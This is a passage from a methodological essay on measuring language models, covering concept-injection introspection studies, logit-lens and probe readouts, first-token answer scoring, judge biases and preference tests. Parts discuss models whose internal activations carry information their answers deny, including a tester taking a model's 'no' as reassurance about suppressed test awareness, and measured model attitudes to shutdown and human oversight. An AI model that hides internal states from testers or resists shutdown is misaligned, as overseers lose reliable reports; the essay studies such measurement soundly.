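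The fixed text prevents the model from inferring the concept from its own steered reply, and the vector no longer acts on the model when it reads the question. Any effect on the answer must therefore come through the cached results. The figures below are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector.

With no further explanation in the prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. By the earlier calculation, detecting that difference from sampled answers would take about 39,000 samples per condition, so a test like Lindsey's would find only denials. The difference is also too small to show that the model noticed anything. On factual questions unrelated to injection, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it could have changed by the same 0.1 points there.

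### Looking at earlier layers

Stronger evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so the total after layer ℓ has the same format as the final one. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to that intermediate total, h_ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

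Applying the softmax, the usual conversion from logits to probabilities, gives the distribution over next words that the model would produce if the remaining layers did nothing.

In Qwen-32B, injection had no visible effect on the probability of "yes" until about layer 48, six layers after the last injected one. The gap between runs with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability approached 100% after an injection. The gap then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

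A layer might favour "yes" whether or not a concept was injected, so the injected runs have to be compared with a baseline without an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues plot that baseline for every layer, but in the text they describe only the gap and give no number for the baseline. The gap shows that late-middle layers distinguish the two kinds of run, in a direction that would favour "yes" at the output. The near-100% value is not a detection rate, because it doesn't account for the baseline. It also isn't necessarily an answer that the last layers suppressed, because the logit lens decodes a layer's activations as if the computation were already finished.

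The researchers suggest, but did not test, three reasons why the signal might fade: training that discourages claims of self-awareness, a lack of such claims in the original training text, or a default answer of "no" to unfamiliar questions.

### An explanation in the prompt

The output changed when the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Injection now raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

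The document must have changed how strongly the injected material affected the answer, because a shift in the operating point cannot explain this increase. On the margin scale, the document alone raised the baseline by about 1.4. The injection added 0.4 without the document and about 4.4 with it. If it had added only 0.4 with the document, the probability would have reached 1.2%. These margins are approximate because they come from average probabilities.

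Other prompts had very different effects. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried four descriptions of the intervention, each either alone or with one of five documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. The best result, 84%, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with meaningless filler text. That question may be easier because a model only has to detect that a concept is prominent, not that anyone intervened. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as retraining worked about as well as the accurate description, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of change had been made.

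The results for larger models were mixed. The table gives balanced accuracy with the accurate description.

| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In Qwen-72B, almost any document helped. In Llama-70B, the explanatory document raised the false-alarm rate to 97%. Balanced accuracy was 37.9%, which implies that the probability of "yes" after an injection was about 73%. The injection still strongly affected the answer, but now pushed it towards "no". All three models showed the same loss of signal in the final layers.

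### Which concept was it?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also gave Qwen-32B a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list five times, read the probabilities of the digits with the logit lens, and left out the "no injection" option when scoring. Their measure was mutual information, the amount by which the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

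I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers injected concept i and the model chose concept j. Guessing gives 0 bits, and identifying nine equally common concepts perfectly gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

With the accurate description, the model reached 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. The highest value in any condition was 1.66 bits. At these three values, an observer who knew the model's choice would be about as uncertain as if there were six, four or three equally likely concepts, respectively, instead of nine.

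Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the explanatory document, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" 43% of the time overall. It identified "truth" in 95.6% of cases, and "cats" and "bread" in less than 1%. Averaged over the nine concepts, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

All these figures come from layer 62, and the information dropped in the last two layers. The highest value came from a prompt under which the yes-or-no answers were at chance. The model's activations can therefore carry information about which concept the researchers injected even when its answers do not reveal an injection.

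### A push towards "yes" on any question

A change in the probability of "yes" is evidence of detection only if the injection doesn't push the model towards "yes" in general. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found such a push in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected a concept into one sentence of a prompt, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and measured the change in the margin between "yes" and "no". For comparison, they used the same injections with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

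The model appeared to be very good at detecting injected concepts because the injections caused a global shift towards "yes". When Hahami and colleagues injected concepts at the earliest layer and the highest strength, the margin moved towards "yes" in 97.3% of trials. The average shift was 3.19, compared with 3.22 on the unrelated questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.01.

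The model would usually still have answered "no", because the shift of 3.19 only raises its margin from −3.96 without an injection to −0.77, where the probability of "yes" is about 32%. A coarse readout would have missed the shift, and the graded readout would have been badly misleading without the unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same pattern, but it used the same model, layers and strengths, so it provides little evidence about whether other models behave this way.

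It is less clear how far this objection applies to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results. They removed the vector before asking the question, but this is not enough to rule out the objection, because Hahami and colleagues also injected only into earlier text and the injection still affected the answer.

The control questions are more informative, but their results depend on how likely "yes" was before the push. For factual questions with obvious answers, that probability is close to 0 or 100%. If it were one in 100,000, the push of 4.4 seen with the explanatory document would raise it only to 0.08%. The small shifts on factual questions therefore cannot rule out a push toward "yes" on all questions. Lindsey's check has a similar weakness, because it counted written answers to questions that the model normally answers with a firm "no".

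Questions without a settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used six of these, and the average probability of "yes" was about 50%. If each question started near that level, a push of 4.4 would raise the probability to about 99%. The largest shift was 8 percentage points, so a uniform push cannot explain the 39.9%.

An effect of injection that varies with the question is harder to rule out. On four questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, it changed these answers more than the answer to the question about injection. With the explanatory document, the answer about injection shifted by a larger amount, 39.1 points, but part of that shift may have the same cause.

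Two further results count against a purely generic effect. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. A push towards "yes" also would not help a model pick the right number from a shuffled list of concepts. The objection therefore weakens the yes-or-no result in Qwen-32B but has little effect on the evidence about concept identity.

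### Asking where the injection was

Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking Llama-8B to locate an injected concept. They showed it ten sentences, injected the concept into one of them, and had the model complete a statement giving the number of the sentence with the injected thought. They took the digit with the highest logit as its answer. At the best combination of layer and strength, the model chose the right sentence 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

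The same model therefore seems unable to detect injections when asked a yes-or-no question, but can locate them very well. Both discrimination abilities disappeared when the injection came at later layers. The prompt told the model that there was an injection, so these results do not show that it would notice one unprompted.

In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the injected sentence. Attention could carry that sentence's location to the answer, so the model could produce the right digit without a separate process for monitoring its own state.

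Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested detection and location with one question. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words or left the activations alone, then asked the model for the word's label, or "none" if there was no injection. They read the answer from the logits for the first token. The table gives averages over six kinds of label.

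| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A general tendency to report something could make a model answer "none" less often, but it could not help the model pick the right position. The figures probably overstate how well the models would locate an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Performance also varied with the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

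Zou and colleagues then traced how these models produce their answers. A group of 32 attention heads, which they call gate heads, influenced whether a model named a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, helped select the position. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models named positions less often, even though the router heads still supplied the location. This is direct evidence that a model can compute where a change occurred and still fail to report it. The result does not explain why the signal fades in Qwen-32B, a different model with a different task.

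### Detecting something without knowing what

Larger open models can also report injections in their written replies. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, 3.6% to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection, as did 4.3% to 31.7% of Llama's. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

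The models named the right concept far less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the models could roughly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but cannot identify it.

Another experiment supports this separation. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen claimed detection about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Many correct names in the original test may therefore have come from the vector pushing the model to say the word. Lederman and Mahowald raise a related objection to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' concept readout. The readout shows that the injection left lasting, concept-specific traces,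 but not that the model recognised them as the result of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Lederman and Mahowald also looked for a hidden signal in trials where the models denied any injection. Using the logit lens, they found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but fell again in late layers. An appendix gives much larger ratios. Injection lowered the ratio on simple factual questions, so the increase was not due to a general preference for "yes".

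The wording around the question can still lead a model to make false claims. Lederman and Mahowald kept the original introduction but asked Qwen whether it could feel its hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one of the layers where detection seemed most genuine, steering made Qwen claim to have hands in 29% of replies and agree with the cow story in 16%. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. The comparison with simple factual questions would not reveal this bias. Running the logit lens on the cow question would be a closer control.

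An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's test on Llama 405B had no successes in 400 trials under the original four conditions. This need not contradict Lederman and Mahowald's results. The attempt used only two concepts, stored the model's weights in 8 bits, and injected at layer 84, with further runs at layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald found the most detection at layer 30, and only 4.3% at layer 70. They also counted claims of detection whether or not the model named the right concept. The null result is evidence that strict successes are rare at those later layers, but it provides little evidence about layer 30.

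A model that correctly reports an injection may be detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial, which had no injection but a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had detected real injections with few false alarms. But when their only options were an injection or nothing, they often classified the prompt manipulation as an injection. Even with a separate option for prompt manipulation, they could not reliably distinguish it from an injection.

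Singh and colleagues infer that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that instructions in the prompt also change the activations, so a model might have access to the change but misidentify its source. They have not run this comparison on Qwen-32B. Detecting a general irregularity could explain that model's yes-or-no answers, but choosing among nine concepts also requires information about which one was planted.

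### Reports at chance and activations well above it

Ferrara asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters to report whether their computation had changed, and found no useful detection in their written reports. The interventions included rescaling activations and switching off parts of the network, which differ from concept injection. In 11,216 matched pairs of trials with and without an intervention, the AUC was 50.07, where 50 is chance. An equivalence test limited any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 points.

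That tight limit applies only to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the two models that supplied all those pairs. Five of the other six models contributed only 10 to 88 pairs each. The pooled estimate also depends on how one counts replies that the scoring program could not read. Counting them as reports of no change moved the estimate below chance, because unreadable replies were more common after an intervention. Neither way of counting produced evidence of detection.

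The written reports did not reflect a change that linear probes could detect in activations close to the output. At the layer where Ferrara intervened, a probe distinguished the two kinds of trial with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At the later layers tested, probes made no errors on the 48 examples held back for testing.

Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report interventions and tested it on 100 new directions. The trained copy identified all 100 interventions and made no false claims in 100 trials without an intervention. This positive control shows that the test can record correct reports and that a model of this size can learn to make them. It cannot show how well the test would detect a much weaker natural ability, but the equivalence test does show this for the written answers of the two main models.

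Those answers were coarse. In every readable trial, the original Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 without one. When Ferrara asked about location, the models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 trials. Hahami and colleagues got an answer every time by forcing a choice among numbered sentences. Their question was also easier to relate to the prompt, because sentences have visible numbers and layers do not.

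### What each readout supports

A tester who steers a model to suppress its awareness of tests might ask whether it has noticed and take "no" as reassurance. In Qwen-32B, that answer had a probability of more than 99% under the default prompt, although the activations carried information about the injected concept. The probability of "yes" on its own would be a poor substitute, since it can rise for reasons unrelated to detection. The claim that a result can support depends on where the researcher reads the model:

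| Readout | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reply naming the concept | The model can report this injection correctly | Whether steering itself supplied the name |
| Probability of "yes" | The injection affects the answer | Whether it would affect similar questions equally |
| Logit lens | A layer distinguishes the runs in a direction that favours "yes" | Whether later layers use this information |
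| Choice of sentence or concept | Information about place or content reaches the point where the researcher reads the choice | Whether the model would notice anything unprompted |
| Linear probe | The activations contain a trace of the intervention | Whether the model uses that trace at all |

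## When the more sensitive readout misleads

A linear probe can find a trace of an intervention that the model never uses, and an injected concept can push a model towards "yes" on any question. In both cases, a graded readout changes for a reason other than the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

### A large internal shift and an unchanged answer

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers, a short passage and a table pairing languages with letters, such as Japanese with K. The model had to identify the passage's language and give the matching letter. Mazaheri then copied in activations from a run with a passage in another language and a different table. If the model used the copied language, it would look up that language in its original table and give a wrong letter that Mazaheri could predict.

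The internal readout was a refinement of the logit lens. Before reading a middle layer as if it were the last, it multiplies the activations by a matrix J_ℓ, which describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer on average:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Mazaheri recorded how high the name of the copied language ranked among the 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary. At layer 39, the name moved up the ranking by an average factor of between 43 and 68, whether the copy included the full activation vector, only the output of the attention step, or only one attention head's part of that output. But across 80 pairs of passages, copying the full vector changed the answer to the predicted letter 29 times, copying the attention output did so once, and copying the single head's part never did.

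The flip counts alone would also mislead, since they suggest that the attention output has no effect. Mazaheri therefore measured how far each patch raised the logit of the predicted letter relative to the other wrong letters. The full vector raised it by 2.56 and the two narrower patches by 0.44 and 0.35. Those smaller shifts are real, but they rarely put the predicted letter first. Across individual trials, the lens reading and this margin correlated at only 0.08 to 0.27, so the size of a shift in the lens is a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

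The lens reading is still partly connected to behaviour. When Mazaheri removed the lens direction for the copied language from the full vector, the predicted letter became 19% to 46% less frequent. Removing the same amount of activation along a random direction made almost no difference. Interventions like this, with the answer margin recorded on the same trials, can show whether an internal reading matters for behaviour.

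The lens readout could also reach a ceiling. Mazaheri's main measure was the language's percentile in the vocabulary, which differs by only 0.0001 between first and twenty-fifth place. The language was most visible at layer 26 by this measure, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a state that they could read from Gemma 3 4B's activations but could not use to change the model's behaviour. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper (an open account) than after one they have settled (a closed account). Walsh and Barkett wrote 756 pairs of prompts, one about an open account and one about a closed one, and took the average difference between their activations at layer 18. The resulting direction also separated open from closed accounts in new prompts.

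They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "closed" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength, but steering the opposite way also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering one way should have raised the bets and steering the other way should have lowered them.

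A simple correlation between the reading and the bet would have been misleading. Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher was associated with a bet 84 francs larger (p < 0.00001). After Walsh and Barkett accounted for prompt features such as topic and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

Steering's failure to change the bets is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the positive control barely worked. For this control, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each account as open or closed, and steering should have changed its answers. Even at twice the strength of the reversed run, steering towards "closed" raised the share of "closed" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12%. A fault also duplicated the instructions in some of these prompts. The steering may have failed to change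 what the model represents about the account, in which case the unchanged bets cannot show whether that representation affects betting.

### A finer rating that is not specific

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight open models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. They asked at every turn of 100 ten-turn conversations per model, and removed each question and answer before continuing. They recorded each rating as the expected digit, a probability-weighted average like the ones used for judges' scores.

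They compared the expected digit with the most probable digit and with a digit sampled from the model. The most probable digit took few values and carried 0.53 to 1.06 of a possible 3.32 bits of information, depending on the state. The expected digit, sorted into the same ten bins, carried 0.85 to 1.54 bits. The sampled digit varied about as much, with 0.87 to 1.69 bits, but part of that variation was noise. The table gives each reading's correlation with a linear probe for the same state, applied at the start of the model's answer.

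| Rated state | Most probable digit | Sampled digit | Expected digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The expected digit does best in every row, but these correlations concern the model's state after it has read the question. A user who asks a model how happy it is presumably wants to know about its state before the question. The associations were much weaker when Martorell and Bianchi applied the probes to the model's previous reply. A probe reading one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.09 to 0.33 when the probes were applied after the question.

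Asking the question moved the probes' readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. Measuring the state had therefore changed it, and reading the rating more finely could not undo that.

The ratings were also barely specific to the state in the question. The rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, compared with the 8 expected from picking one of the four probes at random. A test based on the size of the differences did find slightly more specificity than chance (p = 0.013). In Llama 8B, a change of one standard deviation in the interest probe was associated with a change of 0.77 in the happiness rating, compared with only 0.10 for the happiness probe.

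Steering along a state's direction changed its rating as predicted in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the models seem to use this information. But the expected digit is a more sensitive measure of some mixture of states after the question, and a poor measure of happiness before it. Finding this out required a reading before the question, an unrelated question and probes for other states. The reading after the question may also partly reflect the digit the model is about to give, since both come from the same pass through the model.

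Comparing chosen neurons with random ones can fail to reveal that the chosen neurons also affect other tasks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the margin of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. This comparison doesn't test whether the chosen neurons are specific to capitals, although a researcher could easily conclude from it that they hold knowledge about capitals.

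Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, and the margin hardly changed. The values were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly determine which capital the model named. The model depended on their signal, but there was no evidence that the signal was about Paris or any other city. Swapping in values from a similar question is therefore a stricter test of content than a random control.

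Random directions can also disrupt a model too little to be a fair comparison. Ferrara points out that researchers usually match them to the real intervention by length, although two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. Matching the amount of disruption is better but harder. Ferrara managed it for one of eight models and overshot for another.

### Reading an answer the model is not about to give

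Evaluators often score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D for the first token of the reply. This assumes the model is about to write one of those letters. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked this on six models by comparing the most probable letter with the answer each model wrote. In a survey of opinions, the two disagreed for up to 66.2% of questions in the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% in the largest. In some replies, the model began with "Sure" or refused to answer.

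On the MMLU exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities. An example in the prompt could also distort the probabilities. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a note and a multiple-choice question, and asked how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly. The models had to choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models followed that instruction first. In Qwen3-4B, a letter was the most probable first token for 118 of 120 prompts, and the five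 numbers had a median combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

An evaluation program that rescales those five probabilities to sum to one still returns a forecast that looks normal. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 49.3 for predicting whether a reader would be right, no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", and read the probabilities after those words, the AUC rose to 61.5.

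They recommend reporting how much probability the permitted answers had before rescaling. A low figure is a warning, but it does not prove that the score is worthless. In another of their tests, the words "True" and "False" had a median combined probability below one in a billion, yet comparing their probabilities predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, with an AUC of 66.0.

A high first-token probability on the answer letters doesn't guarantee a reliable reading. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, measured how far the accuracy gap between two models moved when they reworded the instructions in five ways. On questions about graphs, the gap moved by a median of 25 percentage points when they read the answer from the first token, but by only 5 when they added "ANSWER:" to the prompt and read the letter there. The improvement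 extended to Gemma-3-12B, even though it had put nearly all its first-token probability on the four letters. On questions about molecules and music, changing where they read the answer made almost no difference.

Other models give their answer at the first position without help. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) describes a check that avoids guessing the answer's position. Researchers let each model write some answers, find where the letter appears, and measure the probability of the permitted letters there. For three of the models, the permitted letters already had at least 99.99% of the probability at the first position.

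Reading a model's answer at the wrong token position can badly distort one measurement and barely affect another. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had judge models choose the better of two responses, then swapped the order and asked again. In 924 pairs, the judge's most probable first token was not a verdict in at least one order. When the judges were forced to choose between the two verdict tokens on these pairs, the winner changed after the swap 89.7% of the time, almost always because they picked whichever response came first. When they could write before deciding, the winner changed 47.5% of the time.

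The forced choice therefore made the judges look far more biased by order than they were. Yet their overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. On the hard pairs responsible for the problem, the judges were close to guessing with or without the forced choice. Someone choosing a judge by accuracy might never notice the fault, even though it would make a bias audit wrong. All 924 pairs came from small Qwen3 models, because the other judges nearly always began with a verdict.

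### Preference tests that disagree with one another

A numerical scale can be fine-grained and repeatable and still measure something different from another scale with the same name. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, presented eight models with 15 possible outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats. In two formats, the models chose between outcomes or predicted those choices. In two others, Hung raised the penalty attached to an option until the model stopped taking it, stating the penalty in numbers or in words. In the last, the models gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

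Hung then asked how much of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's survives a change of format. If V_s is the variance in these differences that all the formats share, and V_f the variance that depends on the format, the dependence on format is

V_f / (V_s + V_f) = 0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%

Noise alone would produce some apparent dependence. In artificial data generated from the same preferences for every format, the figure averaged 27.8% and was below 36.5% in 95% of runs.

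Repeating each question doesn't solve the problem. With k formats and r repeats, the expected reliability of a model's preference profile is

G = V_s / (V_s + V_f/k + V_e/(kr))

where V_e, the variance between repeats, was 0.3279. Five formats and five repeats give 0.348. Doubling the repeats raises this only to 0.378, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats, if new ones differed from one another as much as these five did.

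The formats agreed only with others in the same family. The correlation was 0.99 between the choices and the predictions of those choices, and 0.86 between the two tests with rising costs. Between these families, the correlations were −0.29 and 0.01. Agreement between closely related formats is therefore weak evidence that a result would hold under other ways of asking. The negative correlation is less certain, because Hung had to write part of the wording for one format and could not completely rule out a reversed scale.

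The 87.6% comes from only five models. Hung excluded the other three, including Claude, because too many of their answers could not be scored. Some outcomes were also much more reliable than the average. Reliability across the formats was 0.894 for models' attitudes to human oversight and 0.305 for shutdown, so a claim about attitudes to oversight has better support than one about shutdown.

Answers can shift even when the response format stays the same. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) tests methods that economists use to find out what people would pay for public goods. Its open-ended question asked models to name a maximum tax in dollars. Letting them reason first multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. A dollar amount can take thousands of values, but that precision is of little use if a small change in procedure more than doubles the answer.

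### Noise and rounding in the logits

Computers store logits with limited precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Adjacent values in this format are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64, so the margin between two logits in these ranges changes in steps. At a probability of 50%, a step of 0.125 changes the probability by about three percentage points.

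Yavuz ran into this problem when measuring the effects of single neurons. The 16-bit logits were too coarse, so Yavuz repeated the study of capital cities in 32-bit precision. A second study used larger models that did not fit in memory at that precision, so Yavuz remeasured some of the interventions with a different batch size and took the largest discrepancy as the noise floor, which was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits depending on the model. Yavuz ignored apparent interactions between neurons unless they were at least three times the noise floor.

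Rounding also often produced exact ties between the two answers, which Yavuz did not count as flips. Averaging over many prompts can recover some of the lost detail, because their logits fall at different points between the rounding steps. But it can't reveal a single neuron's effect on a single prompt if that effect is smaller than a step.

A commercial service's servers can add noise to the log-probabilities it returns. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the log-probabilities fluctuated around an average. Requests that a server processes together can affect one another's results, and successive requests may go to different hardware.

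To detect a real change in a model despite this noise, Chauvin and colleagues collect ten replies from each version, average the log-probability of every token, and compute the mean difference between the versions. They then shuffle the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. In tests on five open models, they compare each model with itself 1,000 times. A refund team that uses a commercial model needs the same check, with identical prompts in both conditions, before it interprets a small shift in the margin.

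Judges also have a noise floor, since they can prefer one of two identical responses. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) calls this preference "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in darkness.

### Significant but too small to matter

Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a single step of further training on one conversation. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for testing the same model on algebra questions. The method's sensitivity is useful to someone who wants to know whether a provider has changed a model at all, but detecting a change doesn't show that users would notice it.

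The more sensitive readout can also mislead in a test of an intervention. Suppose a sentence about the weather raises the stricter refund model's margins by 0.01 on average, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across requests. With 200 requests, each compared with its own control, the standard error is 0.0035, so the shift is significant (p = 0.005). But under greedy decoding, the shift would add roughly one approval per 5,000 requests.

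*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. It advises reporting the effect size and its confidence interval first, and the p-value second. This advice matters even more for logits, which have so little noise that 200 requests can be enough.

The team therefore has to decide which shifts matter, and the control margins can help. In the stricter model, adding 0.2 to every margin would produce about four more approvals per 1,000 requests. If the shop cares about a change of that size, the team should report an effect that matters only when the entire interval for the shift is above 0.2. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) applies the same rule to commercial experiments, where a new feature must improve results enough to justify introducing it.

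The earlier example with 200 requests per arm does not meet this standard. The sentence about loyalty raised the margin by 0.4, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. The result was statistically significant, but the true shift could still be below 0.2. The weather sentence has a real effect, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.017, but it is too small for the shop to care about.

### Which readout should count?

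Some researchers give priority to what a model writes or does, because that is what affects people. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting written answers for this reason. On this view, a customer whose refund the model refuses gains nothing from a 0.4 shift in the margin, and a safety test that counts such shifts as changes in behaviour will raise false alarms. Mazaheri found that three interventions with nearly the same internal reading had very different effects on the answer, which supports this view.

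The opposing argument is that a test covers only a small part of how people will use a model. A shift that changes one answer in 5,000 changes about 200 in a million. For the same reason, Jones and colleagues forecast harmful replies too rare to appear in a test. Small pushes can also add up within one conversation. If nine sentences each added 0.4 to the stricter model's margin, they would move an average request from −3.5 to +0.1, turning a refusal into an approval.

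A shift may also become visible when the prompt changes. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, an explanatory document revealed the effect of an injected concept in Qwen-32B but reversed it in Llama-70B. A small shift under one prompt is therefore a reason to test other prompts, but a poor basis for predicting the results. Similarly, the nine sentences might reinforce one another when combined, or the model might ignore the later ones. The refund team can find out only by putting all nine in one request.

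The argument for graded readouts is much stronger for answer margins than for internal readings, because the team can use the margins to calculate how many decisions a given shift would change. Readings from a lens or a linear probe don't allow this calculation until an experiment connects them to answers. Mazaheri's three patches show that this connection can differ even between interventions at the same layer.

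Some systems use a model's probability as their output, so measuring the output means measuring the probability. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking of chat models, calculates its main score from a judge's probabilities for a single token, as Villuri and colleagues note. A shift too small to change which response the judge prefers can still change a model's score. Similarly, a shop might send a request to a human whenever its model puts the chance of approval above 5%. The probability would then determine which requests a human sees, even if the model's most probable answer was always "no".
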